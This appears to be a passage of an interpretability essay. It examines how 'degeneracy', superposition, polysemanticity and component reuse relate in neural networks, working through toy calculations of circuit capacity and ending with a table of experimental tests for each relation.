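Some interpretability researchers use "degeneracy" for a property of a network's weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls a solution more degenerate if it lies in a broader basin of the loss landscape, which is the network's error as a function of all its weights. Many other settings of the weights in such a basin implement a similar function.

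Take a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and that should multiply it by 6 overall. Its loss could be

$$L=(ab-6)^2 .$$

The weights $a=2$ and $b=3$ give zero loss, but so do $a=1$ and $b=6$, and every other pair whose product is 6. With $L=(a-2)^2+(b-3)^2$, only $a=2$ and $b=3$ give zero loss. Near that pair, the area in which the loss is below a small value $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ when only the product matters, and to $\varepsilon$ for the second loss. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the area by a factor of about 10 in the first case and about 100 in the second. In singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of such loss landscapes, this exponent is called the learning coefficient, and a lower coefficient means more degeneracy.

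The network with the loss $(ab-6)^2$ has degenerate weights but only one circuit, because zeroing either weight stops it from working. Attention heads have the same kind of degeneracy. A head's output to the residual stream depends on the product of two of its weight matrices, so many different pairs of matrices make the head behave identically. None of these pairs gives the network a second way to do its task.

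*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) extends this sense of the word to particular inputs. It describes a method that looks for directions in weight space along which one can ablate the weights without affecting the output on some inputs, and it calls these directions degenerate over that part of the data. For example, the weights that a network uses only for French questions would be degenerate on an English message about the weather. They are unnecessary there because the network doesn't use them on that input, whereas one of two degenerate circuits is unnecessary because the other can perform its function.

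Ablating one part would change nothing in either case, but ablating both candidates should stop the behaviour only if each can substitute for the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues explain why their searches found different circuits by citing self-repair, the fact that many settings of the weights can implement one function, and degeneracy in biology. The point about weights doesn't explain their result, because they compared circuits within models whose weights were fixed. The biological comparison is also loose, because Edelman and Gally were describing the parts of organisms, while the differences between the circuits may come from the search.

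Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves describe the connections found for only one frequency band as by-products of the search. They compare them to spandrels, a biological term for features that arise as side effects of other features rather than as adaptations. Their main conclusion, that different structures need not mean different mechanisms, doesn't depend on calling the result degeneracy.

### Whether superposition explains only polysemanticity

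Writers sometimes use superposition to explain all three relations. Queloz and Beckmann write that almost every neuron is polysemantic because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *The superposition hypothesis* (2025), a personal blog post, explains polysemantic neurons by saying that one neuron can play different roles in many circuits. It also suggests that if combinations of neurons represent a concept, there are probably several circuits for that concept, so removing one "reroutes the model towards another circuit".

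The post calls this a speculation, and it doesn't follow from superposition. A network that stores three features in two neurons represents them by combinations of neurons, but each feature has only one direction, so the network has no second representation to use if it loses a neuron. Without neuron 2, it can't distinguish feature 2 from feature 3, and without neuron 1, feature 1 looks like an empty input.

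Researchers have also proposed that superposition explains other phenomena. Shi and colleagues mention scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance improves with its size, and networks' vulnerability to small malicious changes in their input. This raises the question of whether superposition could also explain reuse or degeneracy.

#### Why superposition might explain neither reuse nor degeneracy

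Training can favour sharing an operation between two tasks that need it, even in a very wide network, because many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the weights for copying a word contribute $C$ to this sum, and the weights connecting that operation to each task contribute another $c$. Two separate copies contribute $2C+2c$ in total and a shared copy contributes $C+2c$, so sharing lowers the sum by $C$ no matter how many neurons are idle.

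This pressure may be too weak to ensure sharing. The name and colour tasks seem to share fewer of their most important heads in GPT-2 XL than in the smaller GPT-2 Medium, which might mean a shortage of heads encourages reuse. Even so, sharing a single operation differs from superposition, because the network doesn't have to separate two features that interfere with each other.

Superposition also makes alternative routes expensive. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a theoretical post on the Alignment Forum, estimates how many small circuits can fit in a larger network. Each circuit has $d$ neurons per layer, the network has $D$, and at most $z$ circuits are active at once. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the maximum number of circuits is

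$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}.$$

If $D=1{,}000$, $d=10$ and $z=2$, this gives 2,500 circuits, compared with 100 if each circuit had its own neurons. If every behaviour has two different circuits, and both are active whenever the behaviour occurs, up to four circuits are active at once. The maximum then falls to 625 circuits, enough for only 312 behaviours. If the second circuit stays inactive until the first fails, the network has room for 1,250 behaviours, still half the original number. There is therefore strong pressure against keeping alternative circuits in a network that uses superposition to save space.

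#### Why it might explain more than polysemanticity

The same calculation shows that superposition can make unrelated circuits share neurons. If 2,500 circuits each need 10 neurons per layer, they need 25,000 in total, but each layer has only 1,000, so each neuron must belong to at least 25 circuits on average. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument about features, and mention preliminary evidence that attention layers also use superposition to fit in more circuits than the number of heads would suggest.

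Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that a layer can share neurons on an even larger scale. Their construction approximates the AND of every pair of $m$ features with a number of neurons that grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, while $m^{2/3}$ is 100. Ignoring the factors that this growth rate leaves out, each neuron would on average have to help compute at least about 5,000 ANDs. They also show that extra error-correcting layers allow this sharing to continue through a deep network.

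Ablating such a neuron might affect many unrelated tasks. The overlap between their circuits would be only physical, because the neuron serves as a different part of each circuit. Superposition can therefore explain why unrelated tasks share neurons, but not why two tasks use the same operation.

It can also make duplicates useful to a network. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each neuron of a small circuit has several copies in the large network, which averages the copies to read the neuron's value. Any two circuits share at most one of these copies, so with $S$ copies, interference from any one other circuit is at most $1/S$ of that circuit's signal. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that uses $S=6$.

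Suppose that a later layer works as long as the average is at least half its normal value. Any three of the six copies are then enough, which gives

$$\binom{6}{3}=20$$

sufficient subsets. They form ten pairs with no copies in common. A researcher might take these for 20 different circuits, but the copies all do the same thing, so this is redundancy rather than degeneracy.

The copies limit how many circuits fit in the network. With $D=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, each circuit neuron gets its copies from a group of 100 neurons, which contains 4,950 pairs. Six copies use 15 of these pairs, and no other circuit may use the same ones, so the network has room for at most $4{,}950/15=330$ circuits. This is far below the rough estimate of 2,500, which ignored constant factors. Superposition still saves neurons overall, but this construction uses some of the saved neurons as duplicates to limit interference.

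In an overlapping code without copies, few subsets of neurons are sufficient. The three idealised neurons in the earlier example are active together only for "social security". If one is missing, the network can no longer distinguish this phrase from any other that activates the remaining two. All three are necessary because each also responds to other phrases.

The many subsets that Yavuz found don't show otherwise. Across the questions whose answers the full group flipped, the smallest subset that could change an answer had between one and eight neurons. But replacing the group's activations with those from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85 to 92 per cent of the answer's margin, depending on the model. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original answer, and a subset that can do that can't necessarily produce a new one. Like Chen and colleagues' theory, the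 results require only that contributions add up, not that directions overlap.

Superposition can also explain physical overlap between unrelated circuits, and it can make duplicates useful, so the claim that it explains only polysemanticity is slightly too strong. But superposition doesn't explain why two tasks share the same operation, or why a network has two structurally different ways of producing one behaviour. It is also only one of several possible causes of polysemanticity.

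### How to test each relation

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron is not enough to show that the neuron is polysemantic. One also has to look for a single property that explains all of the inputs, and check that the network uses the neuron's responses to them.

A test of reuse should show that a component's activity changes with the content of the task, as well as that ablating the component harms both tasks. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, one neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when the two options swapped places. The group of 12 neurons it belonged to also affected ten new questions. These effects don't show that the group performs a general operation for finding capitals, because its activations hardly varied from one question to another.

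A test of degeneracy has to use the same prompts for both circuits. In all three models they studied, Rai and colleagues found variants of the name task where each variant's circuit failed on the other variant. These circuits may use different mechanisms, but each does only part of the task, so they are not alternative ways of doing all of it.

Circuits also have to be compared at the same tolerated error. *ApproxBrain* reports a circuit for which neuron 1167 was necessary at a tolerance of 0.05. Two searches found other circuits without this neuron, with errors of 0.078 and 0.090. Both fail at a tolerance of 0.05, so the original circuit is the only known one of minimum size. At 0.10, there are at least three sufficient circuits, with 148 or 149 neurons. Neuron 86 can partly replace neuron 1167, so simply dividing neurons into necessary and unnecessary ones doesn't describe this case well.

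| Relation | Claim | Test that supports it | Result that would refute it | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | One neuron responds to several unrelated features. | Record the neuron's responses to varied inputs, then change its activation and check that this affects the behaviour tied to each feature. | A single property explains all the responses, or the neuron responds to only one of the features. | Assuming that mixed responses prove superposition, or that different topics must be unrelated features. |
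| Component reuse | One component performs the same operation in several tasks. | Name the operation, patch the component's activations from one task into another, and check that the answer changes as the operation predicts. Compare the effect with that of similar components. | The component performs a different operation in each task, or only supplies a constant signal. | Inferring a shared operation from a list of shared parts, or from an ablation that harms both tasks. |
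| Degeneracy | Structurally different circuits can each produce the same behaviour. | Fix the tolerated error and test each circuit on all the task's prompts. Check that the behaviour survives the removal of either circuit but not both, and that the circuits work differently. | One circuit is insufficient without parts found only in the other, or the circuits are duplicates. | Counting every circuit that a search returns as a separate mechanism, or treating survival of one ablation as proof of a second circuit. |
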